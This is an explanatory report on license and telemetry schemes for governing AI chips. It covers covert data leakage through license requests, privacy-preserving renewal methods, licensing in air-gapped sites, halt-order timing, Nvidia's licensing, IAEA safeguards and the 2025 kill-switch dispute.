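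A license must match the nonce that the block is holding. If a tampered circuit replaced the outgoing nonces with stolen data, the authority would sign the wrong numbers, the blocks would reject the licenses and the chip would stop. An attacker could avoid this by corrupting the random number generator inside the block, so that the block accepts the disguised data as its own nonce. Alternatively, the attacker could make the chip send an extra request and ignore the reply, which from outside would look like an ordinary restart.

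Some of Petrie's blocks would route data around the chip, so a corrupted one might be well placed to copy that data. To guard against sabotage in design or manufacturing, he proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart a sample of finished chips and photographing their circuits. Anyone who can copy the license requests in transit and has the key to the data hidden in them can read that data, even if the licensing authority isn't involved.

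At Petrie's figure of 10 kB per chip per renewal, 10,000 chips renewing once a day could leak 100 MB a day. At that rate, exporting a 1 TB model would take 10,000 days, or about 27 years. Petrie elsewhere assumes two licenses per block per day, which would halve the time. If each chip had 10,000 blocks, it would send 160 kB per renewal, and the fleet could export the model in about 625 days at one renewal a day. These figures assume that every nonce from every chip carries stolen data, so a real leak would be slower.

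The limit does not protect small secrets. A 256-bit encryption key is 32 bytes, the size of two nonces, and a thief who already had an encrypted copy of the model would need only that key. A document of about 1,500 words, long enough to describe the main choices in a training method, would fit in one chip's renewal. Limiting the volume of outgoing data therefore helps protect large model files, but an owner worried about keys or documents has to know what each field contains.

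Some fields are easier to check than others:

| Field | Can the owner check it? |
|---|---|
| Device ID | Yes, against its own inventory |
| Count of licenses used | Yes, because it should go up by one for each license |
| Meter reading | Roughly, against the site's own job records, though the last few digits could hide data |
| Nonce made from a block ID and a counter | Yes, because the owner can predict the next one |
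| Random nonce | No, because every value is equally plausible |
| Chip's signature on a report | Only in part |
| Anything encrypted so that only the authority can read it | No |

Anyone with the public key can confirm that a signature is valid, but they can't tell whether it carries hidden information. Common schemes such as ECDSA allow many valid signatures for the same message, so a corrupted chip could pick one that encodes a few hidden bits. Petrie suggests a counter-based nonce, which removes the random numbers from the request, but if the chip also has to sign its requests, the signatures could still carry hidden bits.

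Even a list of genuine device IDs can carry a message in its order. By calculation, the order of 10,000 IDs could encode nearly 15 kB, unless the owner sorts the list before sending it.

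## Reducing what license renewal reveals

An owner can make license renewals less revealing by sorting the list of device IDs before sending it, which has no downside for anyone. Most other methods also have drawbacks for the authority, which may take longer to stop a chip or lose a clue about where the chip is. The simplest methods change only the renewal schedule, while the most demanding need new cryptography in the chip.

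### Schedules, bulk issue and relays

Suppose the authority sends every chip one license each Monday, and each license covers a week of work at full speed. For a chip that does 10^15 operations per second, that is about 6 × 10^20 operations. A chip used for training then renews as often as an idle one. The schedule hides the workload from the authority, the firm that delivers the licenses and anyone watching the network, although the authority still knows which chips it is licensing.

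Renewing licenses on a schedule hides a chip's usage from the authority, but it also means giving up a tight limit on use. If a chip runs at 40% of capacity, 60% of each license goes unused, and after a year its owner has stockpiled about 31 weeks of full-speed work. A signed proof of use would expose the stockpile, but it would also reveal the usage figures to the authority, so an expiry date is the better remedy.

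Message sizes need similar treatment. If each chip sends 10 kB per renewal, the company with 10,000 chips uploads 100 MB each time. It could always upload 120 MB and fill the rest with data that the authority discards after decrypting the message. A network observer would then see no change until the fleet passed 12,000 chips.

With bulk issue, the authority hands over many licenses at once. If it supplies 13 weekly licenses per chip, it hears from the owner four times a year, and outsiders can't tell what happened in between. But a chip can then do up to 13 weeks of full-speed work after the authority decides to stop it. Bulk issue also requires counters, because the authority can't sign a random nonce before a chip has generated it. Petrie suggests making licenses last for days so that owners have time to repair a broken connection, and a batch would protect them against much longer outages.

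An owner can also run a relay, a computer on its own premises that collects the chips' requests, sends them in one batch and distributes the replies. Outsiders then see only the relay's address, so the authority can no longer infer how the chips are divided between sites.

A relay can hide restarts too. Suppose 10,000 chips need fresh nonces and renew once a day, which averages 417 requests an hour. The relay sends exactly 500 every hour, making up the difference with dummy requests, so a few extra requests from restarted chips don't show. After a power cut at the whole site, the relay would need 20 hours to send all 10,000 requests, so the owner can't both hide the outage and end it quickly. The authority also signs up to 2,000 dummy requests a day and can't tell whether some of them came from smuggled chips.

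Nvidia already offers something like a relay for attestation, a product called Trust Outpost. To run its online attestation service, Nvidia collects IP addresses and certificates that uniquely identify each GPU. Customers can compare the measurements on their own machines, but Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* shows that the software still contacts Nvidia for reference data and certificate status. Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes how Trust Outpost keeps copies of that data on the customer's premises. This should reduce the number of queries that leave the site, but how well it hides individual GPUs depends on what data it requests from Nvidia when it refreshes its copies.

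### Separating approval from delivery

If the regulator approves licenses and the chipmaker delivers them, as Petrie's 2024 design allows, each sees only part of the record, but both still know the device IDs.

A stricter version could hide the IDs from the chipmaker. Once a year, the regulator would sign 52 weekly licenses for each chip, group them into one bundle per week and encrypt each bundle so that only the chips' owner can read it. The chipmaker would give the owner one bundle a week. It would learn that the owner is still collecting licenses and, unless the regulator pads the bundles, roughly how many chips they cover.

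This arrangement gives the regulator a less direct way to stop chips. To refuse a license during the year, it has to tell the chipmaker to withhold a bundle. To bar one chip, it has to supply new bundles without that chip's licenses. In both cases, it has to trust the chipmaker to obey. The owner has to trust the regulator and chipmaker not to compare records, which a government with power over both could order them to do.

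### Publishing every license

The authority can avoid receiving requests altogether by publishing a license for every chip it hasn't barred. This is a broadcast, and it would work as follows:

1. The chipmaker gives the authority the device ID of every chip it sells, and the authority keeps the IDs in a registry.
2. Each week, the authority takes the full list, say 5 million IDs, and removes the ones it has barred.
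3. It writes and signs a license for each remaining chip, with a higher license number than the week before.
4. It publishes all the licenses in a single file.
5. Each site downloads the whole file, and a computer there picks out the licenses for its own chips.
6. Each chip checks its license in the usual way.

A license needs roughly 100 bytes: 16 for the device ID, 8 for the license number, 8 for the allowance and 64 for a common type of signature. A file with one license for each of 5 million chips is about 500 MB and takes 40 seconds to download over an ordinary office connection of 100 megabits per second.

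The request for the file doesn't identify a chip, so the authority learns only that an address downloaded the same file as everyone else. A site can hide even that by getting a copy from someone else, and it can check the signatures to confirm that nobody has altered the licenses.

The authority can still bar a single chip. If the company in Kuala Lumpur reports a chip stolen, the authority leaves that chip's license out of the next file, which then contains 4,999,999 licenses. The thief can download the file but won't find a license for the stolen chip. The company's other 9,999 chips will keep working.

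Broadcasting licenses in a public file weakens the protection against theft, though, because nobody has to apply for one. A thief can collect a new license every week until the authority learns of the theft. A chip smuggled to Shenzhen can also get its licenses from the file, without help from the company that diverted it.

To include a chip in the broadcast file, the authority needs only its device ID. To bar a company, the authority must also know which chips the company owns, including any it bought secondhand, so it needs a good sales registry. Broadcasting therefore removes the log of renewals but leaves the authority with a record of ownership.

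Outsiders could also compare two weeks' public files to see which chips the authority had just barred, and a rival who knew one of the company's device IDs could look up that chip. To prevent this, the authority could list each chip under a code computed from its device ID and the week number. The chip would compute the same code to recognize its license. This works only if device IDs are long and random enough that outsiders can't guess them.

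Like bulk issue, broadcasting requires counters. One license a week for five years uses up 260 fuses per chip, which may be more than existing chips have available, so the authority might have to publish less often. A chip also loses the rest of its license when it restarts, and its owner can't ask for a replacement. The file would therefore have to include spare licenses, and any that a chip didn't use would add to its owner's stockpile. A chip that could safely save its remaining allowance across restarts wouldn't need spares.

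Broadcasting works poorly for the newer design, which has thousands of security blocks on each chip, if each block needs its own license. With 1,000 blocks per chip, the broadcast file grows to 500 GB. A designer could probably avoid this by having all the blocks on a chip accept the same license. Each block would still check the signature and keep its own count.

### What web browsers did

Web browsers have faced a similar choice between asking and downloading. A website proves its identity with a certificate signed by a *certificate authority*, which revokes the certificate if somebody steals the website's private key. To learn of revocations, a browser can use the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to ask the certificate authority about each site the user visits. Alternatively, it can download the authority's certificate revocation list in advance, which names every certificate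 the authority has revoked.

Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, shut down its OCSP service on August 6, 2025. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason. Each request immediately revealed to the certificate authority which website someone was visiting and from which IP address. Let's Encrypt deliberately didn't keep this information, but Aas pointed out that a certificate authority could keep it by accident or be legally compelled to collect it. The service was also a burden to run, handling about 340 billion requests a month at its peak.

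A court or a later government could override a license authority's promise to delete its renewal log, but neither could recover data that the authority never received.

Browsers had largely avoided revocation lists because the lists were so big. Gable (2022), in *A New Life for Certificate Revocation Lists*, calculated that if Let's Encrypt revoked all of its more than 200 million certificates at once, the list would exceed 8 GB. Compression has since solved much of the problem. According to Mozilla's *CRLite*, the raw lists from all certificate authorities add up to 300 MB, but Firefox users download an average of only 300 kB a day. Firefox checks each site's certificate on the user's computer, so neither Mozilla nor the certificate authority learns which sites the user visits.

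Let's Encrypt also splits its list into 128 parts, which Gable says would be at most 70 MB each. The authority could split a license file the same way, into 128 parts of about 4 MB. A site with one chip could then download a single part and reveal only that its chip was one of about 39,000. The company with 10,000 chips would almost certainly need every part if the authority had assigned chips to parts at random. If it had sorted them by date of sale instead, the parts a company downloaded would show roughly when it bought its chips.

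Most software that uses OCSP "fails open", according to Let's Encrypt's *Intent to End OCSP Service*, which means that it carries on if no answer arrives. Chips can't do the same, because the owner of a barred chip could block the answer to keep the chip running. A chip therefore has to stop when it has no fresh license, so a long failure at the authority could shut down compliant data centers. A published file reduces this risk because many servers can hold copies.

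The browser method could also be adapted to use a much smaller file. Each week, the authority could publish one signed, numbered list of *barred* chips, which would serve as the license for every chip not on it. An owner couldn't keep a barred chip running by withholding the list, because the chip wouldn't run without it. Even with 450,000 IDs, roughly the estimated number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, the list would be only about 7 MB.

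| What the authority publishes each week for 5 million chips | File size | Download time at 100 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| One license per chip | 500 MB | 40 seconds |
| Three licenses per chip, to allow for restarts | 1.5 GB | 2 minutes |
| One license per block, with 1,000 blocks per chip | 500 GB | 11 hours |
| One license per block, with 10,000 blocks per chip | 5 TB | 4.6 days |
| A list of 450,000 barred chips | 7 MB | Less than 1 second |

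The short list is easier to cheat than individual licenses. A smuggler who managed to change a chip's ID could pick any number not on the list. With individual licenses, he would need to copy the ID of a chip still receiving them. Petrie's security blocks are also so small that they would have trouble processing a list of that length.

### Signing without seeing

Cryptographers have another approach, in which the owner still sends requests but the authority can't connect them to particular chips.

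A *blind signature* lets someone sign a message without reading it. One common type, RSA, uses numbers hundreds of digits long in practice, but the arithmetic also works with small ones. Suppose the authority's public key consists of the numbers 33 and 3, and its private key is 7. All results are remainders after division by 33.

1. A chip's nonce is 5. The owner's relay picks a secret number, 2, and computes 5 × 2^3 = 40, which leaves a remainder of 7. It sends the 7 to the authority.
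2. The authority signs by raising 7 to the power of its private key. The result, 7^7 = 823,543, leaves a remainder of 28, and the authority returns the 28.
3. The relay divides 28 by its secret number and gets 14, which it gives to the chip.
4. The chip checks the signature with the public key. It computes 14^3 = 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5, the same as its nonce.

The authority has seen only 7 and 28. It can't work backward to the nonce, because a nonce of 4 and a secret number of 10 would also have produced 7.

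Blinding would hide the device ID in a license that names one. Petrie's random nonces don't identify a chip, but a corrupted chip could disguise stolen data as a nonce. With blinding, the relay would multiply the nonce by a random factor before it left the site, so nobody outside could recover the data. The blocks would need a signature scheme that supports this, though. Petrie's main design uses ECDSA, which doesn't lend itself to this simple form of blinding.

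Because the authority can't read what it signs, it can't check the size of the allowance. The usual solution is to give each signing key a fixed allowance. For example, one key might sign only licenses for 10^20 operations, and another only licenses for 10^21.

*Anonymous attestation* hides which chip signed a message, but not the message itself. Unlike an ordinary attestation, it shows only that the signer belongs to a certain group. Suppose chips A, B and C each hold a different secret, and the manufacturer has certified all three. The authority sends a nonce, and one chip answers with a proof that it holds a certified secret. The authority can check the proof with a single public key, but it can't tell which chip answered. The security modules in many PCs support a scheme of this kind, called Direct Anonymous Attestation.

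The authority would also want to stop chip A from requesting ten licenses and passing nine to smuggled chips. The chip can include in each request a tag computed from its secret and the week number. If A makes two requests in the same week, the tags match and the authority refuses the second. The following week A has a new tag, which the authority can't connect to the old one.

*The Privacy Pass Architecture* (Davidson, Iyengar and Wood, 2024) describes Privacy Pass, a complete system for websites built on blind signing. Suppose someone visits a news site through Tor, a network that hides users' addresses, and the site wants evidence that the visitor isn't a bot. The visitor's browser solves a puzzle for an attester. A separate issuer then signs a blinded token, which the browser unblinds and shows to the site. The site learns that a trusted attester approved the visitor, but not who the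 visitor is. Even if all three shared their records, the cryptography would give them no way to match the token to the original request.

In chip licensing, the attester would be whoever checks that a company is entitled to licenses, the issuer would be whoever signs them, and the chip would take the website's role. Privacy Pass also offers the same choice as the one between counters and nonces. A site can accept tokens that the browser collected in advance, or it can send a fresh random challenge that the browser must get signed on the spot.

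A website can keep a list of spent tokens and reject any it sees again, but offline chips can't share such a list. A license that worked on any chip could therefore be reused on all of them. To prevent this, each license must be tied to one chip or nonce, even if the authority doesn't know which.

Davidson and colleagues warn that several practical details can undo the anonymity. An IP address can identify the person making a request, and the attester and issuer can pool what they know. The design assumes that separate bodies won't collude but leaves enforcement to others. An issuer that gave every customer a different key could also recognize each customer's tokens, and even with only a hundred keys, it could tell which of a hundred groups a token came from.

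The last problem affects Petrie's design because he recommends different keys for different batches of chips, so that a thief who steals one key can't unlock every chip. With 5 million chips in 100 batches, 50,000 chips would share each key. But if one company had bought a whole batch, a blinded request for that batch's key would identify the company.

### Refusing one chip

Anonymity conflicts with the main purpose of a license, because an authority can't withhold a license from a particular chip if it doesn't know which chip sent the request.

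Suppose an inspector finds that 500 of the company's 10,000 chips are missing and records their IDs. With ordinary licenses, or a broadcast, the authority can stop licensing those 500. With blind signatures, it can only cut the company's quota to 9,500, and the company decides which chips go unlicensed. It could switch off 500 chips in Kuala Lumpur and send their licenses to the missing ones in Shenzhen. If the requests were fully anonymous, the authority wouldn't know whose quota to cut.

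The authority can regain targeted refusal only by adding a separate way to revoke chips, which could go in at least three places.

The chip itself could check whether it is barred, running only if it had both a blind license and that week's signed list of barred IDs, and its own ID was not on the list. The authority would not learn which requests came from barred chips, but it wouldn't need to, because those chips would not run. This relies on the check inside the chip and requires the authority to publish the list.

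If the attester did the checking, it would compare device IDs with the list of barred chips, reject the 500 and pass the rest to the issuer. The issuer would learn nothing about individual chips, but the attester's log would reveal as much as an ordinary renewal log, so the owner would have to trust the attester with that information.

With anonymous attestation, a chip could also prove that it is not on the list of barred chips without revealing which chip it is. Some existing methods require the chip to do extra work for every entry on the list, which would be manageable with 500 entries but perhaps impractical with 450,000.

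A broadcast mostly avoids the conflict. The authority uses chip IDs to decide in advance which chips may run, and it never has to link a request to a chip. A broadcast offers most of the benefit, with much simpler cryptography, to an owner who mainly wants to hide how busy its chips are and doesn't mind the authority knowing which ones it bought.

An authority can also defeat anonymity by refusing anonymous requests. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* raises this problem for anonymous location checks, since the server's operator can decide to answer only chips that identify themselves. A license issuer could likewise reject blinded requests. To prevent this, owners would need a law or a choice of issuers.

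The same report describes a way to reduce the number of licenses instead. Chips could have permanent basic rules that always allow certain work, such as running a popular model that the authorities have approved as safe. Most chips used for running finished models might then need no license, so their owners would have nothing to renew. Owners who did apply would probably be developing something new, so each application would reveal more. The authority would also give up the power to stop the approved work, even if somebody later discovered that the model was dangerous.

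## Serving air-gapped facilities

Disconnecting a building from outside networks is the most private way to run the chips in it. Governments keep many military and intelligence computers on networks with no link to the internet, which makes their files harder for outside intruders to reach. AI developers are considering the same step to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. Aarne and Petrie add the example of a laboratory that analyzes dangerous biological data on powerful chips. The laboratory might want to assure outsiders that it isn't training a powerful AI model on that data, without telling them what it is doing.

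A scheme that needs a live connection can't cover air-gapped facilities. Each facility would have to connect or do without the chips. Most governments would probably exempt their own armed forces rather than force that choice on them.

Chips exempt from licensing would attract thieves, because they would never need another license. If the chipmaker exempted them by signing firmware without the license check, one leaked copy could unlock every chip of the same model, unless the firmware also checked device IDs. The authority could instead issue each exempt chip one very large license, but in Petrie's 2024 design a chip discards the rest of its license when it powers off, so the exemption would end at the first restart. Under a treaty, the exempt sites would probably be the ones the other side most wanted to check.

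### Carrying licenses in

Petrie's advice for air-gapped chips is brief: email the device IDs to the regulator, or use a web portal. For a site with 10,000 chips, each with a protected counter, the whole procedure might go like this:

1. **Record the device IDs.** Staff do this as the chips arrive, before anyone takes them into the secure area, so the list never has to come out of it.
2. **Apply.** From an ordinary connected office, the owner sends the IDs to the authority, along with anything else it asks for, such as the purpose of use.
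3. **Receive the licenses.** The authority signs a batch of numbered licenses for each chip and returns them directly or through the chipmaker.
4. **Check and copy them.** The owner verifies the signatures and copies the files to a new storage device. At about 100 bytes per license, nine licenses for each of 10,000 chips take up 9 MB.
5. **Carry them in.** A courier takes the storage device to the site. An isolated computer there rejects anything that doesn't have the exact format of a license. The storage device stays inside for good.
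6. **Load them.** The site's internal network delivers the licenses to the chips, which check them in the usual way.
7. **Keep a reserve.** The owner orders the next batch while the site still has enough licenses to survive a late delivery.

Repairs need some planning because the authority may not have licensed the replacement chip's device ID. The site can keep spare chips that are already licensed, but those spares increase the computing it could do after the authority stops issuing licenses.

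An intelligence agency may object even to emailing a list that shows how many chips it has. If the authority publishes licenses for all chips in one public file, the agency can download the whole file and carry it into the facility without sending a list.

### When nonces have to come out

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* states that offline licensing can work in air-gapped facilities, since licenses could be delivered on physical media. This fits the procedure above, in which licenses only travel inward. The claim is much less true for chips that use random nonces, because data must leave the site at every renewal and after every power loss.

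At 16 kB of nonces per chip, the 10,000 chips produce 160 MB each time they renew. Somebody has to carry that file out, send it to the authority, wait for the licenses and carry them back. Petrie (2025) suggests satellite links or storage devices for this, but only as emergency measures when a network fails.

If the round trip takes a day, a power loss at the site leaves all 10,000 chips idle for that day. Stored licenses won't work because none of them matches the new nonces. Batteries and generators protect against power cuts but not against shutdowns for repairs. If each chip powers off once a month and then waits a day for a license, the site loses about 3% of its computing time.

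If a chip combines several kinds of block and even one kind uses random nonces, the site has to send data out. A chip meant for disconnected sites would therefore need counters in every kind of block. Blocks that rely on shared bits can safely accept only about 100 licenses in five years. Monthly deliveries would use 60 of these, leaving about 40 for restarts, or eight a year.

A security officer can inspect the outgoing file to confirm that it is exactly 160 MB, that it contains one nonce per block, and that no chip has sent an extra request. Inspection can't rule out data hidden in the nonces, a risk that matters more to a site protecting encryption keys than to one protecting very large model files.

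### One-way links

A *one-way link*, also called a data diode, is a connection that can physically carry data in only one direction. A common version is an optical fiber with a light source at one end and only a light detector at the other.

An inward link works well with counters. The authority's licenses could arrive every day without a courier, and nothing could leave through the link. The sender gets no reply, so it can't tell whether a file arrived intact and would have to send each one several times. Staff would have to telephone if no usable copy arrived. The link also doesn't stop a malicious file from exploiting a bug in the program that reads it, so the site still needs the format check in step 5.

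A one-way outward link keeps intruders from sending commands in but lets data out, which suits sites where sabotage is a greater concern than theft. Random nonces would require a link in each direction. Together, those links amount to an ordinary two-way connection, although the site can filter each one.

Location checks based on signal delay wouldn't work through filters that review messages, because even a quick automated review could hold up the answer long enough to make it useless.

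### A license server inside the site

The owner could avoid most of these trips if the authority put a license server inside the air gap and let it sign licenses there. The arrangement would work as follows:

1. The authority signs a certificate stating that this server may license these 10,000 chips.
2. It gives the server a quota, for example 45 days of work for each chip.
3. A chip sends its nonces to the server over the site's internal network.
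4. The server signs the licenses and deducts them from the quota.
5. The chip checks the authority's signature on the certificate, then the server's signature on the license.

After a power cut, the chips could be working again within minutes. The 160 MB of nonces would stay inside the facility, and only the server would need renewing from outside. If the server used its own nonce for that, a guard could copy the 16 bytes onto paper.

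The server doesn't make the chips stop any sooner, because it keeps signing licenses until its quota runs out. It also creates a new weak point, because an attacker who extracts the server's key no longer has to defeat thousands of blocks on every chip. The blocks have no clock and can't detect an expired certificate, so the attacker could use the key to keep all 10,000 chips running indefinitely.

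Petrie recommends that the authority keep its own keys in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that use a key without revealing it. The on-site server would need one too, and it would be harder to protect because the owner has physical possession of it. Petrie's blocks would also need changes, since they are designed to check licenses against a public key built into the circuit, not against a server's certificate.

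### A halt order on day 5

Suppose a courier visits every 30 days and brings enough licenses to leave each chip with 45 days of work at full speed. On day 5, the authority decides that the site must stop and issues no more licenses.

An owner who obeys a shutdown order can switch everything off that afternoon. The licenses matter only if the owner refuses or somebody else has seized the site. Then the chips have 40 days of work left, and if they run without a break they stop on day 45. At 10^15 operations per second each, the 10,000 chips could do about 3.5 × 10^25 operations in that time, roughly a third of the 10^26 threshold in the revoked US order. If the licenses have no expiry date, the owner could also spread that work over a longer period by running fewer chips at a time.

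How long the chips can keep running depends on when the order comes. An order on day 29, just before the next delivery, would leave them 16 days, but one issued just after a delivery would leave them 45, so the authority has to plan for 45.

It can shorten that period by allowing the site a smaller reserve, but then an honest owner is more likely to run out of licenses. The last column of the table shows what would happen if a closed road or a broken portal blocked deliveries for ten days, starting on a scheduled delivery day.

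| Deliveries | Licenses held after each delivery | Work left after an order on day 5 | Longest run after any order | Shutdown if deliveries fail for ten days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 30 days | 45 days | 40 days | 45 days | None |
| Every 30 days | 33 days | 28 days | 33 days | 7 days |
| Every 14 days | 20 days | 15 days | 20 days | 4 days |
| Every 7 days | 10 days | 5 days | 10 days | 7 days |
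| Daily, by one-way link | 3 days | Up to 3 days | 3 days | 8 days |

In a seven-day shutdown, the site would lose about 2% of its computing capacity for the year. More frequent token deliveries let the authority stop the chips sooner, but only a reserve of tokens protects the site from a long disruption.

A government office near the site could hold part of the reserve, perhaps 12 days of licenses, and release them only if a delivery failed and no halt order was in force. The site would hold the other 33 days, so a halt order on day 5 would leave it 28 days of work instead of 40. The site could still work through the ten-day disruption, provided the courier could reach the office.

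The size of each license matters as well as the total. A chip that powers off loses, on average, half of the license it is using. If the 45 days come as nine five-day licenses, a chip that powers off twice a month loses about five days of licensed time each month. The 15 spare days would be gone in three months unless the authority sent extra licenses. The authority can't tell a lost license from a saved one without a signed count.

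With one-day licenses, the loss falls to about one day a month, but each chip burns around 377 fuses a year instead of 85. Petrie's purpose-built blocks could supply that many for five years, but existing chips may not have enough spare fuses for either license length.

### Nvidia's disconnected customers

Nvidia already licenses software to customers whose computers have no outside connection. The software lets virtual machines (simulated computers running on a shared server) use a GPU for desktop programs and professional graphics. Nvidia's *License System User Guide* describes a license server that the customer runs on its own premises, "fully disconnected" from Nvidia's licensing portal. The customer downloads licenses from the portal and uploads them to the server by hand.

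Nvidia's *License System Quick Start Guide* explains how to register a server on an air-gapped network. An administrator copies the server's ID, name and description, then enters them on the portal. The portal supplies a license file of at most 20 MB, which the administrator installs on the server. The server then lends licenses to individual machines. A loan lasts one day by default, but the customer can choose any length from ten minutes to a week, according to Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*.

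This is good evidence that the logistics work. The site sends out a few identifiers once, someone carries in a small file, and an on-site server issues short licenses. But the file is valid for up to three years from download. If Nvidia wanted to halt a site on day 5, the server could keep renewing its one-day licenses for about another 1,090 days, so the short licenses would give an authority little control.

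The portal also can't detect whether machines are using a disconnected server's licenses. Nvidia therefore lets a customer detach the licenses on the portal and assign them to another server, even while the old server is still lending them out. The old server presumably keeps lending its copy until the file expires. A software company may be able to tolerate this duplication, but in chip governance it could double a site's allowance. Before reassigning a quota, an authority would have to wait for the old one to run out or send an inspector to see the server wiped.

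Backup servers raise a similar problem. Nvidia supports groups of up to nine, in which the active server sends the others a record of the licenses it has lent. An owner who wanted extra licenses could try separating the servers so that each lent out the full set. An authority could prevent this by dividing the quota among the servers, but then the licenses held by a lost server would be lost too.

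Nvidia's license enforcement is reasonable for paying customers who might forget to renew, but it is much weaker than chip governance would need. An owner trying to evade an export rule would easily get around it. A machine without a license starts at full capability and loses performance after 20 minutes and again after 24 hours. Nvidia restricts some uses only through the customer's contract. The server normally identifies a machine by the address of its network card, and the customer can choose which card's address to use.

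### Keeping the reports on site

A reporting design can also work without a connection if the chips write their reports to a local log. For example, each chip could sign an hourly entry with its running total of operations, an entry number and a fingerprint, or hash, of the previous entry. The hash is a short code computed from that entry, and it changes if anyone alters the entry. Removing an entry from the middle of the log would leave a gap. An owner could still delete the latest entries, so a visiting inspector would also ask the chip to sign its current total together with a fresh nonce.

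At 150 bytes per entry, the 10,000 chips would produce about 1 GB of logs a month. The full log would stay inside the facility, and staff would review a short summary before releasing it. The summary might list 2.1 × 10^25 operations by 10,000 chips in June, along with a 32-byte fingerprint of the whole log. Staff could recompute the fingerprint on a separate computer to check that nobody had replaced it with secret data. They couldn't check a random nonce this way. At the next visit, the inspector could recompute the fingerprint to see whether the owner had changed the log since the summary was released.

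To check where the chips are, the authority would have to rely on visits and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a door or rack between visits. The IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, uses fiber-optic seals that are hard to replace unnoticed. Closing the seal cuts some of the fibers at random, which creates a unique pattern when light shines through the cable. An inspector photographs the pattern and compares it with a new photograph on the next visit. Electronic versions send pulses of light through a loop of fiber and record when anyone opens or closes it.

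| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed log | How much work each chip's meter recorded | Whether the meter was accurate, and what the work was for |
| Reviewed summary | What the owner claims, in a form an inspector can check later | Whether the claim is true, until somebody checks the log |
| Chip signing a nonce in front of an inspector | That the chip was there that day | Where it was the day before |
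| Unbroken seal on a rack | That nobody opened the rack between visits | What the chips inside were computing |
| Camera at the exits | Whether people or equipment left in ways that don't match the site's records | Anything small enough to hide |

In a hybrid design, the courier would carry the summary out and bring the next licenses in. The authority could withhold the licenses if the summary was missing or an inspector had found a broken seal. The chips could keep running on licenses they already had, so withholding new ones would take effect after the same delay as in the courier example.

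### What nuclear inspectors do

The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) distinguishes two ways of using instruments when no inspector is present. In unattended monitoring, cameras and radiation detectors run on their own for long periods. In remote monitoring, they also transmit their data off-site. Data from either kind may have to cross unsecured connections, so the agency has to verify its source and may encrypt it to protect the host country's confidential information.

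Many nuclear sites under IAEA safeguards don't report remotely. The IAEA's *Equipment Used in Safeguards*, an undated page, lists 1,250 surveillance cameras at 250 facilities, with about 420 of the cameras connected to headquarters. Slides from a 2021 conference, published by the American Nuclear Society, list 137 remotely monitored facilities out of 1,314 facilities and other locations under safeguards. They also list 13,612 days of fieldwork. International inspection can therefore work without live data from most sites, but it needs a lot of people.

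Inspectors count the items of material, compare the number with the operator's records, and then use the cameras and seals to preserve what they know until the next visit. According to the IAEA, software detects movement in the images, and inspectors judge whether it fits the facility's reported operations. The same approach would suit chips. At a data center, inspectors could compare images of the exits with the repair log.

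However, chips are harder to watch than nuclear fuel. The head of the agency's surveillance team says cameras can take pictures less often where moving the material requires a crane, but someone could carry an AI chip out in a bag between two pictures. Data center staff also open racks often to replace failed parts, so seals on individual racks would rarely last until the next inspection. Aarne and Petrie warn that a state could let some chips "go missing" and divert them to a secret data center, an excuse that is believable only if chips sometimes disappear anyway. A site could make that excuse much less believable by keeping every failed chip for inspectors to count.

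Undeclared nuclear work can leave minute traces that inspectors detect by environmental sampling. Computing leaves no such residue, so inspectors would have to look for an undeclared data center through its power use, heat or purchases. The IAEA also tests and approves the equipment its inspectors use, whereas a chip's usage meter is part of a product that the chipmaker designed and the owner controls.

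The comparison with nuclear safeguards is weakest for the military sites that make air gaps so important. The recognized nuclear-weapon states keep their weapons programs outside IAEA safeguards, so the nuclear system works partly because it allows the kind of exemption a chip scheme would be trying to avoid.

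## Deciding who holds the signing keys and what limits them

In a license scheme, whoever holds the private signing key can stop the chips by not issuing new licenses. A reporting design gives the authority no such control, but it lets the authority accumulate information about the owner. Both designs concentrate power, and which one concentrates more depends partly on where the owner is.

### Knowledge or control

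One argument against licensing is that the authority can shut down a data center by not issuing new licenses. To close a factory, by contrast, a government normally has to issue an order, which the owner can often contest while the factory keeps running. Officials could threaten to refuse licenses to win concessions unrelated to AI, and a bug in the issuing software could idle millions of chips.

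Halting chips by withholding a license is hard to hide. The owner notices, can complain in public or in court, and can use the chips again as soon as a license arrives. Telemetry reports can harm an owner without the owner noticing, because the owner may never find out who has read them. If a competitor learns from them that a new model is coming, the leak can't be undone. An authority could also collect reports to enforce export rules and later use them in a tax case or a trade negotiation.

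How much licensing adds to telemetry depends largely on whether the authority already has legal power over the chips' owner. US officials with a court order can seize chips in Texas, so they mostly lack information about what is there. They can't seize chips in Shanghai, where telemetry might support sanctions but licensing would let Washington shut down machines inside another country.

Licensing probably concentrates more power than telemetry does, because it works on owners the authority couldn't otherwise reach and because an accident can do as much damage as abuse. But it is easier to limit. Designers can split a signing key among several bodies or let some work run without a license, whereas no technical measure controls what an official does with a telemetry report after reading it. A hybrid design gives the authority both kinds of power.

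### The kill-switch dispute

At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over what it called "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip that the Trump administration was just allowing back into China. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, by the security researcher Bruce Schneier (2025), quotes the regulator's claim that US experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown in Nvidia's chips.

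The regulator seems to have treated a proposal as an existing feature. The White House and members of both houses of Congress had suggested location checks, but the Taipei Times reported that there were no formal rules or technical requirements. Nvidia denied that its chips had any such features. The worry still had some basis, because days after the summons Michael Kratsios, the White House science policy director, confirmed that officials were discussing software or physical changes to chips for better location tracking. A buyer also has to consider what a later firmware update could add.

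On August 5 Nvidia replied with a statement in English and Chinese by David Reber Jr., its chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber argues that a built-in kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", create a single point of failure and damage trust in American technology. He compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake after the sale. He accepts monitoring software and features such as "find my phone", as long as they are optional and the user controls them.

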